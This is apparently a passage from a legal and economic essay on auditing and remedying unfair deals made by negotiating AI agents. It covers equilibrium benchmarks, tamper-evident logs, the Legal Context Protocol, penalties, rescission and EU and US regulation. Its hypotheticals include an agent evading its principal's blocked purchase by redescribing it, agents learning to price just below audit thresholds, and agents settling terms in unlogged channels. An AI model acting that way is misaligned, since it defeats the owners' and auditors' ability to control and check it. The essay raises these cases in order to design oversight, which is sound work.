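Liang and Xu audited their agents against a calculated perfect Bayesian equilibrium instead of against other agents. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. The perfect Bayesian version is for games in which one side has private information, as the buyer in the study's supply contract did about demand. Each side acts on its beliefs about what it cannot see and updates them sensibly after every offer. When the seller opened, its equilibrium offer was one that a high-demand buyer would accept at once and a low-demand buyer would counter. The seller would then accept the counteroffer.

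This gave Liang and Xu a correct answer for the timing, quantity and payment of every deal. Their audit measures how much value remains after losses from delay, how the two sides divide it, and how often an agent accepts a loss. Because the audit uses an outside standard, it can reveal problems that a comparison between agents would miss, such as delay common to all of them. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average to reach a deal, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium.

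A simpler model, published by the economist Ariel Rubinstein in 1982, shows why the equilibrium is nevertheless a bad test of fairness. Liang and Xu use the model as a reference for cases in which nothing is hidden. Two sides take turns proposing a split, and each has a discount factor for delay, *d*ₛ for the seller and *d*ᵦ for the buyer.

Let *x* be the share the seller gets when it proposes and *y* the share the buyer gets when it proposes. The seller only has to offer the buyer what waiting a round would be worth, which is *d*ᵦ*y*, so *x* = 1 − *d*ᵦ*y*. By the same reasoning, *y* = 1 − *d*ₛ*x*. Together these give

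*x* = (1 − *d*ᵦ) / (1 − *d*ₛ*d*ᵦ).

If both factors are 0.9 and the café proposes first, it gets 52.6 percent of the $4,000 surplus, for a price of about $8,105, which is almost exactly the rerun median. If the pizzeria's old oven has broken down and its factor falls to 0.4, the café's share rises to 93.75 percent and the price to $9,750.

An audit against this equilibrium would find almost nothing wrong with $9,800. Under the calculation, whoever can wait gets nearly everything because the other side is desperate. Courts also enforce many bargains with people in a hurry, so a court and the audit may agree about this sale. But desperation is one reason courts examine a deal more closely, while in the equilibrium calculation it is just another number.

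A deal obtained by a threat can also be an equilibrium. If the café is given a move that has the pizzeria's owner prosecuted, and the threat is believable, the new game has an equilibrium in which the pizzeria pays more to avoid prosecution. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand which moves are allowed, and the law of duress is meant to settle that.

The law also does not require anyone to play an equilibrium. When the three flagship models negotiated with one another, Gemini-3-Pro strayed furthest from the benchmark because it took more than the theory predicted, but that is not evidence of wrongdoing. Liang and Xu acknowledge that each new setting needs its own equilibrium. Working one out may be worthwhile for a standard supply contract that a firm signs every week, but hardly for the sale of a used oven.

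### The records an auditor needs

None of these checks works without records. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that an audit needs to establish what an agent did and in what context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who was responsible, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence.

A check can show that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the log has too little information to tell. One missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, however much else the log contains. If the pizzeria's log has every message but no price limit, an auditor cannot say whether its agent exceeded the limit by agreeing to $16,500. Software that reported such a deal as "no violation found" would be misleading.

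A log can easily omit context that an auditor needs. If it shows only that the pizzeria's agent accepted $9,800 at 2:14 a.m., the deal looks like an ordinary sale. The auditor would not learn that the pizzeria's own controls had blocked the first attempt, and that the agent evaded its principal by trying again with a different description of the purchase.

The log must also be hard to alter. Nian and colleagues rank four levels of protection, from weakest to strongest: none, logs that only allow new entries, logs in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, and logs with digital signatures. With linked fingerprints, changing the twelfth message breaks every later link. But a café that controls the whole log could rewrite the message and rebuild the chain, so somebody else should hold a copy of the latest fingerprint. Few existing systems offer such protection, and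 delay seems a weak excuse, since in one test, checking each action beforehand and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

### What the Legal Context Protocol records

The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers private dispute resolution, launched the Legal Context Protocol with the company Integra Ledger in June 2026. The protocol lets AI agents find a deal's legal terms and later prove what those terms were. Google and IBM are among the founding contributors.

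The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes a process in which a buyer's agent downloads the terms before it commits and computes their fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document. The payment record includes the same code, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either side can recompute the code to show which document applied. The protocol does not slow or block a deal, so any pause for a person's approval has to come from the buyer's own controls.

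Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires much less than this at minimum. A seller must publish one file with one required field, a link to its terms. The fingerprint is optional and belongs to the second of four levels. The third adds a signed acceptance. The fourth adds details for resolving disputes and can connect to an outside company that keeps fuller records.

| Record | Needed for | In the protocol |
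|---|---|---|
| Terms | Hidden or harsh clauses | Link required; fingerprint optional |
| Acceptance | Showing who agreed and when | Signed at the third level |
| Mandate, including the price limit | Surplus share; check for losses | Optional buyer policy outside the core standard |
| Model version and settings | Reruns | No field in the published examples |
| Offers and messages | Threats, pressure, real haggling | Only if an outside provider keeps them |
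| Disclosures about limits, deadlines and commissions | What each side knew; divided loyalty | Only as far as they appear in stored messages |

These limits are deliberate. The Legal Context Protocol's *Relationship to Authorization Protocols* leaves the buyer's authorization, the agent's identity and the chain of authority to other systems. Bridget McCormack, president of the American Arbitration Association, says in its *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* that the protocol is "totally agnostic on how good AI is" on either side. A capability gap is therefore outside the protocol's purpose.

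Legal Context Protocol's *In Practice* gives an invented example of what the fullest version can do. A hospital's agent negotiates the price of an MRI scanner from $189,500 down to $185,000, but the manufacturer delivers a different model worth $95,000. Six stored exchanges and a signed order prove which model the hospital bought. If the hospital had instead complained that $185,000 was exploitative, an auditor could check the same file for duress, because it would show the offers and any threats. The auditor could not calculate the surplus share or properly rerun the negotiation, because the file would not show the most the hospital would pay, the manufacturer's costs or which AI models negotiated.

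The most useful addition would be a sealed record of each principal's mandate. Legal Context Protocol already describes a *Buyer Policy*, a statement of the conditions under which an agent may buy, but does not require one. The pizzeria could write its limit into such a statement before the negotiation, send only the statement's fingerprint to a third party, and reveal the statement if an auditor asked. The statement would have to include random text. Otherwise the café's agent could discover the limit by computing the fingerprint of every round number up to $20,000 and looking for a match.

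### Private prices and false ones

A sealed mandate also helps with the most obvious objection to the surplus share, which is that reservation prices are private and both sides have reason to misstate them. If the café claims afterward that it would have refused anything below $9,500, its share of the surplus at $9,800 falls from 95 to 60 percent. The pizzeria could likewise turn its small gain into an $800 loss by claiming that its limit was $9,000.

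Writing the figures down beforehand stops people from inventing them after a dispute begins, but the figures may still be inaccurate. A careful buyer who would pay $10,000 may tell its agent to stop at $9,000, as it might with a human broker. An auditor who treats the limit in the mandate as the buyer's real valuation may then find losses that the buyer didn't suffer.

Spot checks with penalties could discourage outright lies. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study this for agencies that pay benefits based on what applicants report about themselves. Someone who gains *G* from a false report and pays a penalty *F* if caught has no reason to lie when the chance of a check is at least *G*/*F*. If a false reservation price would save the café a $1,700 refund and the penalty is $10,000, the auditor has to check at least 17 percent of such claims.

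In the model, the people who lie are those who would get least by telling the truth. For ovens, that suggests false figures would come mostly from sellers with the worst deals to hide, the cases where an auditor needs accurate figures. The model also assumes that a check reveals the lie. An agency can look at an applicant's bank account, but no document proves the lowest price a café would have taken for its oven. The price over market can be calculated without knowing either side's secret limit, so it is the safer measure wherever similar goods have a known price.

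### Agents that learn the threshold

If an auditor flags every price at twice the market price or above, a seller's agent has good reason to stop at $15,900, which is 1.99 times the market price. A company that trains its agent to earn money and avoid flags may get one that prices just below the cut-off without being told to, and the audit would then miss sales it was meant to catch.

One answer is to audit without a fixed price threshold. Das and colleagues' best policies give each possible report a chance of being audited, high enough to make the most tempting lies unprofitable. Applied to prices, the chance could rise steadily with the markup. Suppose the penalty for a price obtained improperly is $20,000. The auditor could examine 5 percent of sales for each $1,000 above market, or 9 percent of sales at $9,800 and about 40 percent at $15,900. Every extra dollar in the price then adds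 a dollar to the expected penalty, so a seller using improper methods has no reason to prefer one price over another. A seller with a clean transcript pays no penalty at any price, as the law requires.

An auditor can also look directly for signs that an agent is gaming a price threshold. If a seller has 400 sales between 1.9 and 2 times the market price and three between 2 and 2.1 times, its agent has probably found a threshold at twice the market price and is keeping its prices just below it.

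It is harder to stop an agent from shifting its gain to where nobody measures it. The café could charge $8,000 and make the pizzeria responsible for past claims about the oven, or the agents could settle the awkward part in an unlogged channel. The vague American standard helps here because a judge can consider tricks that no formula covers, though it also creates uncertainty for businesses.

### What single-deal checks miss

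In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, buyers with weak agents overpaid by up to about 2 percent. No check on a single sale would find an overcharge that small if the product's price varies by around 10 percent from one purchase to the next. Across 2,500 purchases, however, the average is accurate to about 0.2 percent, so a 2 percent overcharge is ten times as large as the likely error.

An auditor could therefore compare what users of different shopping assistants paid the same retailer for the same goods. A gap would not prove that the retailer targeted anyone, because people with cheap assistants may also shop at different times or accept slower delivery. Test purchases would be more convincing if the auditor gave agents identical mandates, assigned their models at random and checked whether the retailer's prices depended on the model. Where the law can condemn a whole system of conduct, as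 in Australia, this evidence would be much more useful than one customer's complaint about $6.

These comparisons should include negotiations that failed. *E-Commerce Bench* has a separate safeguard against an agent that takes one excellent deal and abandons the rest. Such an agent would score very well if only completed deals counted. The agents that won the most in each deal were the ones that sometimes held out until talks collapsed.

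Patterns in the terms can matter more than patterns in the price. McCormack gives the example of a manufacturer whose purchasing agent, through a configuration error, accepts a clause making the manufacturer pay for claims caused by its suppliers' own conduct. The agent signs 12,000 contracts over one weekend. Each price may be ordinary, so the price measures would miss the problem, but a count of how often each clause appears would show that one absent on Friday was in thousands of contracts by Sunday. The count has to run that weekend because by Monday the manufacturer is accepting goods and paying invoices with notice of the terms, and a firm that takes the benefit of a contract may lose the right to challenge it.

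## Setting a deal aside, and who decides

Even if the bakery notices the problem, hires a lawyer and proves duress or undue influence, it may not get the lower price it wants for the oven. The usual remedy is rescission, which undoes the whole deal, so the bakery returns the oven and the café returns the $8,900.

The bakery normally has to pay for its use of the oven too. If it used the oven for two months and renting one costs $300 a month, it gets back $8,300. A replacement costs about $8,000 and takes a month to arrive. The bakery is therefore about $300 better off, before counting legal fees and the month without an oven.

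A judge who finds a contract or clause unconscionable has more options. Under section 2-302, the judge can refuse to enforce the contract, remove a clause and enforce the rest, or limit how a clause applies. If the café's agent had obtained a clause making the bakery pay for claims about the oven's past, the judge could remove that clause and leave the sale in place.

However, section 2-302 only lets a court decline to enforce a deal, and American courts have often refused to award damages under it. That mattered less to the buyers in *Williams*, *Jones* and *Frostifresh*, who still owed money and could stop paying. AI agents usually pay at once, so the bakery would be asking for a refund, which is harder to get.

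### Acting in time

The victim of duress or undue influence can also lose the right to rescind by waiting. In the English case *North Ocean Shipping v Hyundai* (1979), a shipyard demanded 10 percent more for a half-built tanker after the dollar lost value. The buyers needed the ship for a profitable charter, so they paid. The judge found duress, but the buyers had taken delivery in November 1974 and made no claim until the following July. He held that they had affirmed the deal by then. By contrast, Loral, the radar maker, demanded its money back three days after the last delivery of gears and won.

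With AI agents, it is unclear when the time starts. A podcast episode from Consumer Finance Monitor discusses how ratification, the acceptance of a deal after the fact, could bind companies to contracts their agents negotiated. If a court treats everything the bakery's agent saw as known to the owner, her time might start on the night of the sale. It would be fairer to start it when a person at the bakery could reasonably have reviewed the messages. An agent that gave in to forty reminders presumably did not detect anything wrong, so there was no knowledge of the flaw to attribute to the owner.

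### Whether a court should write a new price

Some American judges have lowered the price of a bad bargain instead of cancelling it, as they did with the freezer in *Jones* and the loan in *Carboni*. The UNIDROIT Principles, model rules for international commercial contracts, let either party ask a court to adapt a contract that gave one side an unjustified and excessive advantage.

English courts have been stricter. In *TSB Bank v Camfield* (1995), a husband told his wife that a charge over their home would secure at most £15,000 of business debt, but it had no limit. Although she had been willing to risk £15,000, the Court of Appeal released her from the whole charge because it thought it could only set the charge aside entirely or leave it in place. The High Court of Australia took the opposite view that year in *Vadasz v Pioneer Concrete*. A director had signed a guarantee believing that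 it covered only his company's future debts, and the court held him to it for those debts.

Another objection is that repricing does too little to deter wrongdoers. In *Banco Español de Crédito v Camino* (2012), a Spanish judge had reduced the default interest on a car loan from 29 to 19 percent. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that national judges must strike out an unfair term in a consumer contract rather than soften it, because a business that risks only a reduction still has an incentive to use such terms. The California Supreme Court was more flexible in *Ramirez v. Charter Communications* (2024). It rejected any fixed limit on how many unfair clauses a judge may cut from a contract, but told judges to consider whether cutting them would encourage employers to write more.

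If a judge did reprice the oven, the market price of $8,000 would be easier to defend than a price from rerunning the negotiation with equally capable agents. A rerun is a poor guide because its result depends so much on which model the agents use.

### Goods that have moved on

Undoing a sale is harder when the weaker agent was the seller. Say the bakery owns $10,000 worth of flour in a warehouse, where ownership can change without the flour being moved. At midnight, after an improper threat, its agent sells the flour to a trader for $4,000. By 12:04, two more agents have bought and resold it.

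The trader's contract is voidable, not void, so the last buyer keeps the flour if they paid in good faith. The bakery can claim only money from the trader, who may have none left.

Four minutes is too short for an original owner to take the steps that rescinded the sale in *Car and Universal Finance v Caldwell* (1965), when owners had more time. In that case, a man sold his Jaguar for a check that bounced the next day. He could not find the buyer, so he told the police and the Automobile Association. The English Court of Appeal held that this was enough to rescind the sale, so he still owned the car when the cheat resold it a few days later.

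Later buyers are protected only if they acted in good faith. If the second buyer's agent saw the midnight messages, a court would have to decide whether the agent's knowledge of the threat counts as the buyer's, and the same question would arise at every resale. Making such contracts void instead of voidable would avoid that question, but an innocent pizzeria would lose flour it had already made into dough.

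Services cannot be returned, so courts account for their value in money. In *O'Sullivan v Management Agency* (1985), the singer Gilbert O'Sullivan had his management and recording contracts set aside for undue influence after years of making records and giving concerts. The Court of Appeal made his managers give up their profits but let them keep reasonable pay for their work, including some profit. Similarly, a caterer whose agent used improper pressure could keep the value of the food.

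The money can also be hard to recover. Consumer Finance Monitor points to the growing use of stablecoins, digital tokens tied to an ordinary currency, for payments that nobody can reverse. A court can still order repayment, but the victim then has to find the recipient and collect.

### Rules for mistakes by software

Electronic-commerce law has its own rules on errors, which seem at first to avoid these difficulties. Under section 10 of UETA, if the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting changes or errors in electronic records and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of a change or error that the other would have caught by following the procedure.

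Another part of section 10 protects individuals who make an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent. They can avoid the effect of the error if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must also give prompt notice, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. A shopper who types 100 instead of 1 when ordering mugs could use this rule, provided she has not used any of them.

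Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, read the rule more broadly. In their example, the shopper's own AI assistant orders the 100 mugs, and they think she could reverse the purchase if the assistant gave her no way to catch the error. They stress that a contract cannot remove this right. *Delegating to Machines*, a set of conference slides, describes the rule as covering an error that the individual made. That is closer to the statute's wording, under which a mistake by the shopper's software is not clearly her own. She has a better argument if she mistyped an instruction to the assistant, because the error would be hers and the assistant belongs to another company.

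Errors outside these provisions fall under the ordinary law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood give the example of an agent that books a hotel in Paris, France, for a traveler attending a conference in Paris, Texas. Under section 153 of the *Restatement*, the traveler can get out of the booking only if the mistake concerned a basic assumption and materially hurt her, and she did not bear the risk of it. The hotel must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the booking must be unconscionable. A note telling the hotel about the conference in Texas would help her a lot.

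UNCITRAL's Model Law has a separate rule on unexpected actions by automated systems. The other party may not rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

| What happened | UETA section 10 | UNCITRAL's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A shopper types 100 mugs instead of 1 | Helps if she had no chance to correct it | Does not apply, since a person made the error |
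| Her agent orders 100 instead of 1 | Disputed | Helps if the shop should have realized |
| The bakery's agent writes that the oven is worth at most $9,000, then pays $14,000 | Probably no help | Probably helps |
| The bakery's agent pays $9,400, above its secret limit | Probably no help | No help, since the café could not know |
| The bakery's agent pays $8,900 after forty reminders | No help | No help |

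The last sale fails both tests because the agent bought the right oven at a price its owner had allowed. She may be surprised at how it reached that price, but it did not misread a number. Both rules deal with software that did something its user had not meant it to do, and this agent did the intended job badly.

### Losses too small to sue over

Many exploitative deals would never reach a judge. When a retailer overcharges the users of one shopping assistant by $6 a purchase, no customer will pay a filing fee to get the money back.

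A class action can combine such claims. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that Bridget McCormack and David Hoffman expect some class actions over errors that software repeats in thousands or millions of transactions. Customers who dealt with copies of the same flawed agent have something in common, but unconscionability and undue influence usually depend on each buyer's circumstances, which makes a group claim harder.

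The retailer's terms may also exclude class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained about $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. California treated most bans on class actions in consumer contracts as unconscionable, but the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode that rule, so the couple had to arbitrate alone.

AI could make individual claims cheaper, because the assistant that overpaid might also detect the overcharge and file the complaint. Mass claims can put pressure on a company even without a class action. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate separately with 5,010 couriers. The company's fees alone were $1,900 per courier, or about $9.5 million in total. The threat of such fees works just as well when the claims are weak, so it is a crude way to protect buyers.

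### Courts, arbitrators and platforms

Courts have barely begun to address purchases by AI agents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) noted that courts had yet to apply the common law of agency to autonomous AI. In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described by Gilbert + Tobin, a chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website.

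Around August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, canceled a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the court held, on the evidence before it, that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems under the federal computer-fraud statute. Neither case concerned the fairness of a price, and no court appears to have set aside a deal because one AI agent outbargained another.

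In their 2026 paper, *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming*, McCormack and Hoffman think that waiting for such rulings would be a mistake. According to the American Arbitration Association's summary, *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, they argue that markets will not supply the missing infrastructure by themselves and that courts will apply doctrines designed for people, with costly and unpredictable results. They conclude that the companies building these systems should work out in advance how to establish consent, authority and a trustworthy record.

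GLEIF (2026), the foundation that oversees a global system of identity codes for companies, is less worried about the doctrines because it thinks existing law can already allocate responsibility. It thinks the practical need is for ways to prove who authorized what. GLEIF and McCormack, who runs an arbitration body, each recommend more of what they supply. They are probably right about the records, but perfect records would not help the bakery in the $8,900 deal, because they would prove that its agent agreed to a price it had authority to pay.

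Arbitrators can decide faster than courts and can have technical expertise. But their decisions are often private, so the next seller would not learn of a ruling that forty reminders were too many. A retailer that arbitrates every month also knows the system far better than a customer who does it once.

Platforms are faster still, and FBT Gibbons expects platform terms, marketplace agreements and payment contracts to settle many disputes before courts or regulators do. For example, in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated selling briefly sent many share prices to absurd levels, American stock exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60 percent away from earlier prices. The exchanges chose that cutoff after the crash. Someone who had bought at 59 percent below the earlier price kept the shares, while someone who had bought at 61 percent below lost them. Regulators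 later approved percentages fixed in advance.

Such a rule suits shares, which have a known price every second. Used ovens have no such price, and a marketplace that earns a commission on every sale has little reason to cancel many sales.

Card networks already reverse some purchases through chargebacks. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the merchant can bear the loss unless it proves that the cardholder authorized the payment, which is difficult when software made it. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) describes an agent that books a flight matching every instruction but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveler could argue that he never authorized an unusable ticket. It would be harder to argue that he never authorized a high price within his budget. If that argument succeeded, any shopper who regretted a purchase could reclaim the money from the merchant.

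### What regulators could do

A regulator can act without waiting for a customer to bring a $6 complaint. Australia's regulator can already challenge a whole system of conduct, and the European Commission wants more power of its own. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act*, which it proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace 27 national versions of the rules on unfair commercial practices with one regulation.

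EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the Commission could investigate certain widespread violations itself and fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the act enters into force.

The proposal would do little about a capability gap. It protects only consumers, so it would not cover the bakery. Its article on personalized pricing bans harmful prices based on profiling only if the seller is reasonably sure it is dealing with a child or a vulnerable person. The definition of vulnerability covers age, disability, credulity and serious misfortunes that impair judgment. A healthy adult with a poor shopping assistant does not fit any of these very well, so the ban might not apply to the retailer with the $6 markup.

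US Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on June 29, 2026. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* compares the danger it addresses to hiring a real estate agent who secretly works for the seller. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), covered platforms would have to admit authorized outside agents on the same terms as human users. Shoppers could then replace a platform's assistant with a better one, if they can tell which is better.

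### Whether voiding deals hurts the weaker side

Economists and lawyers have long warned that canceling harsh bargains can hurt the people it is meant to help. Richard Epstein argued in *Unconscionability* (1975) that courts should use the doctrine against fraud, duress and incapacity that are hard to prove, not against terms they dislike. He even defended the clause in *Williams* that let the store repossess everything. Furniture loses value quickly, so a store without that security might demand a larger down payment, which a poor customer could not afford. Alan Schwartz added in 1977 that banning a harsh term because buyers are poor leaves them just as poor, with fewer choices.

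The same could happen with AI agents. Suppose a dealer bargains fairly and sells 1,000 ovens to buyers with weak agents. If courts wrongly cancel 20 of those sales, at a cost of $3,000 each, the dealer loses $60,000 and has to charge about $60 more per oven to recover it. If it can recognize weak agents, it may charge only their users more, or refuse to deal with them. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the Commission's own review of consumer law raised a similar possibility, that some traders might keep automated tools out because users might challenge contracts they had not consented to.

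Defenders of the tests can answer that these costs come from wrong decisions. A rule that cancels only deals made through threats or deception adds little to honest sellers' costs, and it is meant to discourage sellers who use those tactics. It may also make buyers more willing to use AI agents.

But the ordinary remedies are a weak deterrent. Suppose a seller gains *G* from an improper deal, and the victim has a chance *c* of successfully challenging it. If the court only takes back the gain, the seller still expects to keep (1 − *c*)*G*. With a gain of $900 and a 5 percent chance of a successful challenge, the seller expects to keep $855 per deal. To remove the expected profit, the seller would have to lose *G*/*c*, or $18,000, each time a challenge succeeded.

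No court would order that over one oven. A regulator's fine could come closer, especially if the seller has repeated the practice thousands of times. Epstein's objection is stronger against cancelling a deal only because of a high price or a capability gap, since honest sellers cannot easily tell which of their sales might be cancelled.

### Protection before the deal

Rules that apply before or just after a sale avoid much of this argument because they don't require proof of exploitation. EU consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, as BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. William Fry's *World Consumer Rights Day (Part 1)* lists a mandatory online "withdrawal button" among the changes for 2026.

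Unlike the legal tests, this right covers deals that are merely bad. A shopper's agent could keep comparing prices for two weeks after a purchase and cancel if it had overpaid. Sellers would pass on the cost of the extra returns, so careful buyers would subsidize careless ones here too. The right has exceptions, such as custom-made goods and hotel rooms booked for particular dates, and it does not protect businesses.

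Under the Digital Fairness Act, according to Legal 500, consumers would decide when first using an agent whether to confirm every contract, only those meeting criteria such as a maximum price, or none. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whichever setting the consumer chose. This requirement would have exposed the assistant that bought at $450 instead of $425. Financial services are exempt.

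Confirmation works less well against a capability gap. A consumer who sees a price of $89 and remembers setting a limit of $90 will probably click yes, and may then find it harder to challenge the deal. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticizes the proposal for leaving people to protect themselves and fears a repeat of cookie banners. She writes mainly about off switches for addictive features, but people could tire of confirming purchases just as quickly.

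CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a think-tank paper by Christoph Busch, proposes building consent and redress into the protocols that agents use to trade. A protocol could, for example, hold a large payment until morning, which would give the owner of the warehouse flour time to object before anyone resold it. Busch thinks regulators now risk more by waiting than by acting early, because business practices become hard to change once a market settles. For fast-moving goods, though, a night's delay could cost more than the occasional bad deal.

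The law could also require providers to disclose how well their agents bargain, as measured by standard tests against stronger opponents. This would address the bakery's complaint that it could not see what it was choosing. Buyers should see the results before they pick an agent, but the agent should not have to reveal its score when it negotiates, because a café that learned it was facing one of the weakest models on the market would know to hold out for more.
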